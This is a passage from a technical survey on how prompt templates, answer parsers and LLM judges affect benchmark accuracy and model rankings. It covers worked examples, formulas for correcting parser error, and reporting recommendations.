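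Some paraphrases may also have altered the question. People who compared about 1,250 pairs agreed that the two versions meant exactly the same thing in 92% to 98% of cases, depending on the benchmark. On GSM8K, every model's average accuracy over the paraphrases was 3 to 6 points below its accuracy on the original questions, while its majority-vote accuracy was usually closer to the original accuracy. One or two faulty paraphrases per question could produce that pattern, so the conflict rates are probably somewhat too high. Larger models and models that reasoned at length before answering were more stable, but neither group was fully consistent.

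Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, looked for the cause inside the model. At each layer, a model represents the prompt as a list of numbers, h. For two prompts with the same meaning, they estimate how far apart the log-probabilities of the correct next token, y, can be:

|log P(y | h₁) − log P(y | h₀)| ≤ ‖g‖ × ‖h₁ − h₀‖

Here g is the gradient, which measures how strongly the log-probability responds to small changes in h₀. If a model brought equivalent prompts closer together from layer to layer, the right-hand side could become small, and both prompts would give y nearly the same probability. In Llama 3.2 3B, the distance between the prompts instead grew from almost 0 to about 70. When Liu and Chu forced this distance to zero at one layer, the model became less sensitive to the prompt. They also found that the template usually influenced the model's raw token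 scores more than the question did.

The inequality gives only an upper limit, so the actual difference may be small even when the limit is high. It also relies on an approximation that works for small distances, but Liu and Chu found large ones. Their models had at most 4 billion parameters, and they measured probabilities instead of written answers. The study therefore gives a plausible reason for unstable token-probability scores, but is weaker evidence about what a large chat model writes. The probes in *Revisiting Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models for Text Classification* also suggested that a vague prompt affects the model's internal processing on multiple-choice questions.

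### Holding the outputs fixed

An evaluator can separate the two explanations by saving the outputs from every template and scoring them twice, once with the usual parser and once with a careful reader. If the sensitivity comes from the scoring, the reader should find almost the same accuracy under every template and the same result for each item. If it comes from the model, the reader's scores should vary across templates about as much as the parser's, because the model's answers differ.

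Both explanations can also be partly true. In an invented example, a model classifies 100 reviews with two templates:

| | Template A | Template B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right according to the parser | 76 | 58 | 18 |
| Right according to a careful reader | 80 | 78 | 2 |

Scoring accounts for 16 of the 18 points. But suppose 68 reviews are right with both templates, 12 only with A and 10 only with B. The template has changed the result for 22 reviews, even though the reader's two scores are almost equal. Hua and colleagues would emphasize the drop from 18 points to 2, and Faghih and colleagues would emphasize the 22 reviews. The two findings are compatible because a template can change many single answers while barely changing the average.

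In two of Hua and colleagues' benchmarks, MATH and NarrativeQA, the outputs stay fixed when the scorer changes, because both scorers evaluate generated text. Changing the scorer made no difference to the stability of the ranking on MATH but a large difference on NarrativeQA. The rigid method for NarrativeQA counts shared words, so "Fifty years" gets half credit when the reference answer is "50 years", and a template that leads a model to spell out numbers will lower the model's score.

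*EuroLLM-22B* (2026), a technical report on a European language model, includes a direct comparison of scorers on fixed outputs. Its researchers ran three other models on four benchmarks and drew 100 examples from each. Every prompt asked the model to finish with "the answer is X". The researchers then scored the same outputs with regular expressions, with three judges whose verdicts they averaged, and with one human annotator. The judges and the annotator both saw the correct answer. Each cell gives the accuracy in percent in that order (regular expressions / judges / human):

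| | MMLU | MMLU-Pro | GSM8K | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 84 / 88.7 / 89 | 56 / 66.3 / 66 | 57 / 92.3 / 92 | 42 / 49.3 / 50 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 79 / 84 / 85 | 59 / 73.7 / 73 | 59 / 90 / 90 | 54 / 64 / 62 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 80 / 80 / 80 | 59 / 61 / 59 | 82 / 93 / 93 | 46 / 46.3 / 46 |

The regular expressions' scores differed from the human score by 10.7 points on average, and the judges' scores by 0.6 points. The regular expressions missed at least 35 of Llama's 92 correct answers on GSM8K, apparently because of formatting such as bold type or a box around the number. They also placed Gemma ahead of Qwen on MMLU, while the judges and the annotator placed Qwen ahead.

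Gemma followed the requested format more closely, and the regular expressions matched its human score exactly on three of the four benchmarks. On MMLU-Pro they came closer to the human score than the judges, which overrated Gemma by 2 points. The comparison used only one prompt per benchmark, so it does not measure prompt sensitivity, but it shows how large a scoring effect could be. A template that got Llama to write plain numbers could raise its GSM8K score by as much as 35 points without making it better at mathematics.

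For instruction-tuned models with clear prompts, rigid scoring can explain many of the largest differences in average accuracy. It doesn't explain why some individual answers still change between prompts when a person or a good LLM judge scores them. Hua and colleagues' result may not extend to other kinds of prompt change, since they paraphrased whole templates and didn't test the small changes in punctuation and spacing that FormatSpread makes.

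### How reliable are judges?

Replacing a parser with a judge adds another prompt, the judge's instructions. Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026) measured the effect of that prompt and of other design choices in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* They had Gemini 3.1 Pro answer 600 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions on many subjects. Ten recent models then judged the answers against the correct ones, using three prompts of different lengths and two levels of reasoning effort, for a total of 60 combinations.

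The judges were right 96.5% of the time on average, and the worst combination reached 92.7%. Less reasoning effort made no clear difference. These figures may be somewhat too high, because the researchers treated the judges' verdict as correct whenever at least 90% of the combinations agreed on it. This happened for 553 of the 600 items, and any error that nearly all the judges shared would have counted as correct.

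The direction of the errors depended much more on the design. Vaugrante and Hagendorff define leniency as the share of a judge's errors in which it accepts a wrong answer. It was 81.3% with the shortest prompt and 52.4% with the longest. If e is the judge's error rate and L its leniency, wrong acceptances raise the measured accuracy by eL and wrong rejections lower it by e(1 − L), so

bias = e × (2L − 1)

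With an error rate of 3.5%, the short judge prompt would raise a model's score by about 2.2 points and the long one by 0.2. The wording of the judge's prompt can therefore change a score by about 2 points, which is much smaller than the differences rigid parsers can cause but enough to reverse a close comparison.

Under the longer prompt, the judge must reject an answer whose reasoning contains a critical error, even if the final result matches. The shorter prompt was a minimal instruction, so the longer one probably changed the definition of a correct answer as well as clarifying the task. That change may explain some of the extra strictness. For a classification test, the judge's prompt should state that only the label counts. Hua and colleagues did this by instructing the judge to ignore any explanation.

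The choice of judge model mattered most. On average, two judges that differed only in the model disagreed on 4.1% of all items and on 36.5% of the 47 ambiguous ones. On items where nearly all the combinations agreed, GPT-5.5 erred only by rejecting answers it should have accepted, and Gemini 3.7 Flash erred only by accepting answers it should have rejected. Gemini 3.7 Flash was judging answers from another Google model, so it may have favored a familiar style, but the experiment can't confirm this.

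If one template produces more hedged or unfinished answers than another, the judge's leniency affects that template's score more, so part of the measured spread between templates comes from the judge.

*JudgeSense* (2026) tests language-model judges on 880 items, each with two wordings of the judge's instruction, and measures how consistent their verdicts are. It deliberately treats correctness as a separate question, so a judge that gave the same wrong verdict under both wordings of every item would get a perfect score. The paper also notes that a judge may contradict itself when it receives the identical prompt twice. To measure the effect of rewording, an evaluator therefore has to repeat the original prompt as well and compare the two rates of disagreement.

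No style of judge prompt seems to solve the problem. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) compared 50 judge prompts on six features, including the role they assign to the judge and how they present the criteria. None of these features was consistently associated with better agreement between judge models. Using several judges is more promising. When Vaugrante and Hagendorff had judges rate the sentiment and toxicity of sentences, averaging across three different models reduced the bias by more than a third.

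### Judging with a reference answer

The judges that Hua and colleagues, the *EuroLLM-22B* researchers and Vaugrante and Hagendorff used to mark answers right or wrong all saw the correct answer. Without it, a judge has to work out for itself whether the answer is right, which is a much harder task. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, measured the difference on answers that Qwen 2.5 7B had given to the hardest MATH problems. A rule-based program could check these answers reliably, so it served as the standard. The table gives each method's agreement with it as Scott's π, a measure much like Cohen's kappa:

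| Method | Agreement |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3, with the correct answer | 0.98 |
| Qwen 3 1.7B, with the correct answer | 0.97 |
| DeepSeek V3, without the correct answer | 0.72 |
| Multiple-choice version of the same problems | 0.26 |
| Most probable option, with no options in the prompt | 0.07 |

The last two rows use different tasks from the others, so their low figures don't mean that those methods misread answers. They do show that token probabilities and written answers can measure different abilities, which is another reason not to assume that switching between them changes only the scorer. A model can often recognize the right option without being able to produce it, and 85% of the disagreements in the multiple-choice version were of this kind. A model with 1.7 billion parameters that could see the correct answer did far better than one with 671 billion that couldn't.

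Chandak and colleagues found a similar pattern on MMLU-Pro and GPQA, where human annotators graded the answers. Recent models that graded with the correct answer in view agreed with the annotators about as well as the annotators agreed with each other. When strong models graded without it, more than 80% of their errors came from accepting wrong answers.

These results apply only to questions with a single correct answer. Many multiple-choice questions don't have one without the answer options, and removing the unsuitable questions cut the datasets by more than half. The researchers also did not test whether a model could fool the judge by giving a vague answer or several answers at once.

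Classification suits this method because every item has a reference label and there are few labels to confuse. The judge only has to decide whether "The reviewer had low hopes but enjoyed the film" means positive. But a right-or-wrong verdict doesn't record which wrong label the model chose, and macro F1 needs that whenever there are more than two categories. The evaluator can instead hide the correct label and ask the judge which category the output names. This also prevents the judge from favoring the correct label when an answer is vague, though the judge may then answer the item itself instead of extracting the model's answer, as xFinder sometimes did.

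## How can models be compared when rankings depend on these choices?

Changing the template or parser affects some models' scores more than others, so the evaluator's choices can determine which model ranks first. Su and colleagues could reorder models just by changing the delimiter. Parupudi (2026), in *There Is No Neutral Harness*, varied several choices at once and recorded every result.

Twelve open instruction-tuned models with 3 to 70 billion parameters answered the same 3,679 four-option questions under 26 configurations, each a combination of template, option order and scoring method. Twenty-four configurations combined each of four templates with six option orders and used generation scoring, which parses the model's written answer. The other two compared the token probabilities of the options' full texts. The default configuration uses generation scoring, labels the options with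 letters and keeps their original order.

| Configurations | First place | Accuracy of the winner |
|---|---|---|
| Plain letters (6) | Gemma 4 31B in all 6 | 87.3–88.6% |
| Letters in parentheses (6) | Gemma 4 31B in all 6 | 81.5–82.5% |
| Digits (6) | Qwen 3 14B in all 6 | 60.1–62.8% |
| Longer instruction, with letters (6) | Gemma 4 31B in 4, Qwen 3 14B in 2 | 74.2–75.4% |
| Token probabilities (2) | Llama 3.3 70B in 1, Mixtral 8x7B in 1 | 60.5–61.0% |

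Eight of the 12 models reached the top three under at least one configuration. Mixtral ranked eleventh under the default configuration but first under one of the two token-probability configurations, where it led by only three questions. Llama 3.3 70B won the other by one question. The top model still varies when these two configurations are excluded, with Gemma winning some of the rest by a median of about 180 questions and Qwen winning the others by a median of about 100.

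The results don't show how much of this comes from parsing. Parupudi limited each output to eight tokens and counted unparsed outputs as wrong. The plain-letter template ends with "Answer with the letter only", but the digit template ends with "Answer (1-4)", so a model that began its reply with a sentence could run out of tokens before reaching a digit. The letter parser also converts the output to capitals before looking for a lone A, B, C or D, so it would read "This is a hard question" as option A. Parupudi leaves separating wrong answers from unparsed ones to future work.

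### Items that depend on the configuration

Parupudi calls an item fragile for a model if the model gets it right under some configurations and wrong under others. On average, models got 85% of the items they answered correctly under the default configuration wrong under at least one other. Fragile items accounted for 95.7% of the accuracy gap between models next to each other in the default ranking. On items where both models had stable results, their numbers of correct answers differed by at most one.

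Parupudi concludes that the stable items do not support the order of neighboring models, and recommends comparing models only on those items. Doing so would discard most of the test, because each pair had only 72 to 336 stable items. An item is stable only if it has the same result in all 26 configurations for both models, including configurations in which a model does little better than chance. Stable items are probably very easy or very hard, and two models would agree on most of those.

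A ranking can be consistent even when it depends on fragile items. In the paper, Mixtral 8x7B leads Llama 3.2 3B by 8.2 points in the default configuration, and fragile items account for the whole gap, yet Llama does not outscore Mixtral in any of the 26 configurations. Counting the configurations in which each model leads seems more useful than checking how much of the gap comes from fragile items. Gemma 4 12B, for example, is 0.1 points ahead of Qwen 3 14B by default but behind it in 21 of the 26.

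A smaller test makes the winner less certain. With random sets of 100 questions, an average of 5.1 models came first under at least one configuration, compared with four on the full set.

### When each model gets its best prompt

Aali, Mohsin and colleagues (2025), in *Structured Prompts Improve Evaluation of Language Models*, asked what happens when each model uses the prompt that suits it best. They started from HELM, a Stanford benchmarking project whose leaderboards usually use the same prompt for every model. They ran six models on seven benchmarks with HELM's prompt and four alternatives. One alternative put the same instruction in a more structured layout, another added a request for step-by-step reasoning to that layout, and two came from an automatic search for good demonstrations or instructions.

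With each model's best prompt, the ranking changed on five of the seven benchmarks. These are three of the reversals:

| Benchmark | HELM's prompt | Each model's best prompt |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | o3-mini 77.1%, Claude 3.7 Sonnet 76.3% | Claude 3.7 Sonnet 80.6%, o3-mini 78.4% |
| GSM8K | Gemini 2.0 Flash 84.0%, GPT-4o 81.1% | GPT-4o 90.7%, Gemini 2.0 Flash 84.2% |
| MedCalc-Bench (medical calculations) | o3-mini 34.0%, Claude 3.7 Sonnet 21.0% | Claude 3.7 Sonnet 35.3%, o3-mini 34.7% |

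Some of these differences are too small to rank the models. The scores on MMLU-Pro have margins of error of about 2.4 to 3.1 points, so the two models could be equally good with either prompt. On MedCalc-Bench, o3-mini clearly lost its 13-point lead, but Claude's new lead is within the margin of error. GPT-4o's new lead on GSM8K is well outside its margin. The ranking of the six models by average score across all seven benchmarks did not change.

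Most of the improvement came from letting the models reason. The average score rose from 61.4% to 66.2% when the structured prompt asked for reasoning, and the automatic searches then added about 0.1 points. o3-mini, which reasons before answering regardless of the prompt, gained only 2.3 points over HELM's prompt, while the other models gained 4.8 to 12.6. HELM's prompt had therefore put the other models at a disadvantage, which is a different problem from a parser misreading their answers.

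### Five prompts for the same classification task

Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026), in *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, tested ten small instruction-tuned models with five prompt variants on each of five tasks, including film reviews (SST-2) and news topics (AG News). The position of the instruction had a large effect on these two. One variant gave the instruction and the labels before the text and asked for the answer after it, while three others kept the instruction next to the text. The table gives accuracy in percent for the five main models, with each model's rank in parentheses:

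| Model | SST-2, instruction next to text | SST-2, instruction moved | AG News, instruction next to text | AG News, instruction moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 92.3 (1) | 48.8 (4) | 78.7 (3) | 33.8 (4) |
| Phi-4-mini | 92.1 (2) | 86.0 (1) | 81.8 (2) | 47.4 (2) |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 89.7 (3) | 83.2 (2) | 89.2 (1) | 66.0 (1) |
| Mistral 7B | 88.4 (4) | 43.4 (5) | 73.9 (5) | 41.6 (3) |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 84.2 (5) | 62.0 (3) | 74.7 (4) | 27.6 (5) |

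Moving the instruction lowered every model's accuracy on both tasks, by 6 to 47 points. On SST-2, Gemma fell from first place to fourth and Llama rose from last to third. The same change made little difference on the two reasoning benchmarks. Karmakar and Chatterjee suggest that models may treat a single sentence separated from its instruction as text to continue, but they did not test this.

Parsing may account for part of the loss. SST-2 has two categories of roughly equal size, so random guessing would score about 50%, and Mistral's 43.4% suggests that some of its outputs matched neither label. A 7-billion-parameter reasoning model from DeepSeek had a spread of 91.6 points on SST-2, so its worst score was at most 8.4%. Outputs were limited to 32 tokens, so this model was probably still reasoning when it reached the limit.

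Rankings can also be stable. *TREAT* (2025) used several prompts for each of its programming tasks and found considerable differences in scores, but the vast majority of models kept their rank. Templates can also affect comparisons other than model rankings. *Understanding Evaluation Illusion in Diffusion Large Language Models* (2026) studied models that generate text by filling in masked tokens over multiple steps. On GSM8K, a good template raised accuracy far more than additional steps did, so a poor template could hide the effect the researchers wanted to measure.

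### Which template should count?

An evaluator can give all models one shared template, give each model its best template, or average each model's scores over many templates. In this invented example, the three methods have three different winners:

| | Template 1 | Template 2 | Template 3 | Best | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 81% | 82% | 83% | 83% | **82%** |
| Model B | 70% | 90% | 77% | **90%** | 79% |
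| Model C | **85%** | 74% | 78% | 85% | 79% |

A single shared template shows which model does best with that exact prompt. A company needs to know this if it already has a prompt that it can't change. In the example, a company that uses template 1 should choose model C. The result is weak evidence about other prompts, and it favors models that happen to suit the template.

Comparing models on their best templates shows how well each one can do after someone has tuned the prompt for it, which is what a developer building one application would want to know. The developer has to pick the template on one set of items and measure accuracy on another, because the highest of several scores is partly luck. Suppose ten templates all have a true accuracy of 80%, and the evaluator tests each on 500 items. If their random errors were independent, the highest score would average about 82.8%. The bias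 is smaller when all the templates share the same items, but it favors whichever model was tested with more templates. Aali and colleagues warn that optimizing prompts for benchmarks could encourage leaderboard gaming, and they say evaluators should report how much searching they did.

A model's average accuracy across templates shows what to expect when the evaluator can't control the prompt's wording, for example because users write their own prompts. The average depends on which templates are included, since a few strange ones can lower it even for a model that handles all the ordinary ones well.

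Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues (2024), in *State of What Art?*, made the case for choosing the measure by its purpose. They recommend the maximum for specific applications and the average for developers who present a new model. For a platform with many uses, they propose a combined score:

combined score = maximum × (1 − (maximum − average))

In one of their tasks, finding a rhyming word, Falcon 7B scored 0.74 with its best template and 0.17 on average. Its combined score is 0.74 × 0.43 = 0.32. The formula is a convention, and another could weigh the two parts differently. *Evaluation is All You Need* (2025) argues that published results should emphasize a model's stable performance over its peak performance.

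### From one template to hundreds

In 2024, most benchmarks still had a single instruction for each task. Mizrahi and colleagues had GPT-3.5 paraphrase these instructions, removed the faulty versions by hand, and kept about 240 per task for one benchmark and 175 for another. They measured how well the paraphrases agreed on the order of the models with Kendall's W. If m templates each rank n models, and Rᵢ is the sum of the ranks that model i receives, then

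W = 12 × Σ(Rᵢ − R̄)² / (m²(n³ − n))

where R̄ is the average of the rank sums. W is 1 if all templates give the same order and close to 0 if their orders are unrelated. For example, if two templates rank three models 1, 2, 3 and 2, 1, 3, the rank sums are 3, 3 and 6, and W is 0.75.

On ten simple language tasks, such as writing a word without a certain letter, W was between 0.27 and 0.54. On 15 harder tasks, all classification or multiple choice, it was between 0.63 and 0.87. Rankings may have been more stable on the harder tasks because the prompts included an example of the required answer format, which would reduce parsing errors. Even on these tasks, the model T0pp ranked first of 11 with one paraphrase and ninth with another.

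The manual checking showed that between 10% and 16% of the paraphrases were faulty, but including them barely changed the ranking by average or maximum score.

Running hundreds of templates is expensive. To estimate an average cheaply, Mizrahi and colleagues drew a random paraphrase for every item, so one pass through the test cost no more than usual. This does not reveal how much the templates differ from one another. Maia Polo, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs*, introduced PromptEval, which estimates the score of every template from a small share of the possible tests. Its simplest version gives each template a quality θᵢ and each item a difficulty βⱼ, and assumes that

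P(template i gets item j right) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − βⱼ))

With a template of quality 1, a model has a 73% chance of correctly answering an item of difficulty 0 and a 27% chance of correctly answering one of difficulty 2. PromptEval tests a sample of template-item pairs in which every template and every item appears about equally often. It fits the template qualities θ and item difficulties β to the results, uses the formula to estimate results for the untested pairs, and averages over the items to get each template's score.

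For 100 templates on MMLU, PromptEval took about as many model calls as two ordinary runs, or 2% of the calls needed to test every template in full. Its estimates were good for typical templates, but the best and worst templates needed more tests. Its formula assumes that a better template is better for every item. Sadrieh found instead that templates often help with some items and hurt with others, so PromptEval's estimates are safer to use for a template's overall score than for single items.

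Maia Polo and colleagues also ran 15 open models on MMLU with all 100 templates. Llama 3 70B came first overall with every template. Within single subjects, however, the spread across templates averaged around 10 points for most models, so a clear leader overall may not lead in the subject a user cares about. In a separate test, they varied the instructions to a language model judge, and the ranking of four similar models changed under 36% of the judge's prompts.

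Later projects have made it easier to evaluate models with several prompts. *ReliableEval* (Lior, Habba and colleagues, 2025) offers a method for estimating how many randomly drawn prompts are needed for a reliable result. *DOVE* (Habba, Arviv and colleagues, 2025) is a dataset of model outputs for prompts that differ in several ways at once, such as wording, delimiter and option labels, so researchers can study combinations without running the models again. NVIDIA's *SCORE Leaderboard* tests models with all correct answers moved to the same option, which reveals a model's preference for certain letters that shuffling hides.

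### A procedure for comparing models

An evaluator should fix the templates, the label words, the answer dictionary and the rule for unparsed outputs before seeing any test scores. Otherwise the evaluator may be tempted to keep adjusting them until the result looks right, which will tend to favor whichever model gets the most attention. The evaluator can develop these on items outside the test set, using outputs from every model in the comparison.

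A pilot run can help decide how many templates to use. If a model's accuracy varies across templates with a standard deviation of 4 points, the average over k randomly chosen templates has a standard error of 4/√k points, which is 1.8 for five templates and 1.3 for ten. *Evaluation is All You Need* uses a similar calculation to decide how many times to repeat a test whose results vary at random.

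Every model then answers the same items with every template. The evaluator saves the complete outputs, exact prompts, model versions, output limit and sampling settings.

Karmakar and Chatterjee needed their saved outputs when a prompt that asked for reasoning seemed to ruin their models' scores on ARC-Challenge. Their parser accepted an answer only if the output or its last line began with the correct letter. They rescored the same outputs with regular expressions, and also returned each output to its model with "Final answer:" added and only the option letters permitted:

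| Accuracy on ARC-Challenge, in percent | Other prompts | Reasoning prompt, first parser | Regular expressions | Forced letter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 89.7 | 10.4 | 71.0 | 89.6 |
| Phi-4-mini | 84.2 | 18.0 | 84.8 | 86.2 |
| Mistral 7B | 78.3 | 12.8 | 74.8 | 76.6 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 75.1 | 9.8 | 71.2 | 73.2 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 70.5 | 19.8 | 75.8 | 78.6 |

Gemma ranked first with the first parser, Phi with the regular expressions, and Qwen with the forced letter. Qwen came last with the regular expressions because it sometimes repeated one letter or reached the output limit, and the parser picked up the wrong letter. Forcing a letter avoids that problem, but the model then gives a new answer.

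When two parsers disagree, reading the outputs usually shows which one is wrong. Two parsers can also make the same mistake, so the evaluator needs people to label a random sample that includes outputs on which the parsers agree. These people should record the label each output gives without seeing the correct label or the model's name.

### Correcting a score for parser errors

The hand-labeled sample gives estimates of m, the share of right answers that the parser marks wrong, and f, the share of other answers that it marks right. Solving the earlier formula for the true accuracy gives

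true accuracy = (measured accuracy − f) / (1 − m − f)

For a measured accuracy of 0.724, with m = 0.10 and f = 0.02, this is 0.704 / 0.88 = 0.80.

The evaluator has to estimate the error rates separately for each model, because models phrase their answers differently. Suppose a second model has a measured accuracy of 0.78 and follows the requested format closely, so its m is only 0.01, with f still at 0.02. Its true accuracy is 0.76 / 0.97 = 0.78, slightly below the first model's 0.80. If the evaluator used the first model's error rates for both, the second model would get 0.76 / 0.88 = 0.86 and appear well ahead. If the templates lead to different kinds of output, the evaluator also has to estimate the error rates separately for each template.

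The number of labeled outputs needed to estimate an error rate p to within w, with 95% confidence, is approximately

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / w²

For an error rate of 5% and a margin of 2 points, the evaluator needs 3.84 × 0.0475 / 0.0004, or about 460, outputs of the relevant kind. If the model is 80% accurate, the evaluator has to label about 575 outputs to get 460 right answers and about 2,300 to get 460 wrong ones.

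It is often easier to sample separately from the outputs the parser marked right and those it marked wrong. In the first example, about 99.4% of the outputs marked right are actually right, as are 29% of those marked wrong, so the true accuracy is 0.724 × 0.994 + 0.276 × 0.29 = 0.80. Most of the uncertainty is in the outputs marked wrong, so most of the outputs checked by hand should come from that group.

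The corrected score is still an estimate. If m could be anywhere from 0.08 to 0.12 in the first example, the true accuracy could be from 0.78 to 0.82, too wide a range to rank the first model above the second. The formula also fails when the parser misses nearly everything. With m = 1 and f = 0, as with the strict parser for security logs, it divides zero by zero. The evaluator should therefore fix the obvious faults first, rescore all the models' saved outputs, and correct only for the errors that remain.

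### What to report

A comparison should report the average and spread of each model's accuracy over a stated set of templates, and the parse failure rate for every combination of model, template and true class. An average failure rate can hide a template with which parsing almost always fails. Karmakar and Chatterjee also asked their models to state their confidence. For Mistral 7B on film reviews, their parser could read the stated confidence in 0.2% of outputs with one template and in at least 94% with each of three others. The average over the four templates was 72%.

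They also recommend printing each template word for word, including where the instruction appears, and publishing the exact rule that turns an output into a label. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) adds that a comparison should state how the software picks each token, which can also change the ranking, and that benchmark releases should include the outputs for each item where possible.

With results for each item, readers can check whether a small lead is likely to be due to chance. They need only the items that one model got right and the other got wrong. Suppose model A leads model B by 2 points on 1,000 items. If A alone is right on 25 items and B alone on 5, chance is an unlikely explanation. If the counts are 110 and 90, equally good models would produce a split at least that uneven about one time in six. Readers can repeat this count for each template to see whether the same model stays ahead.
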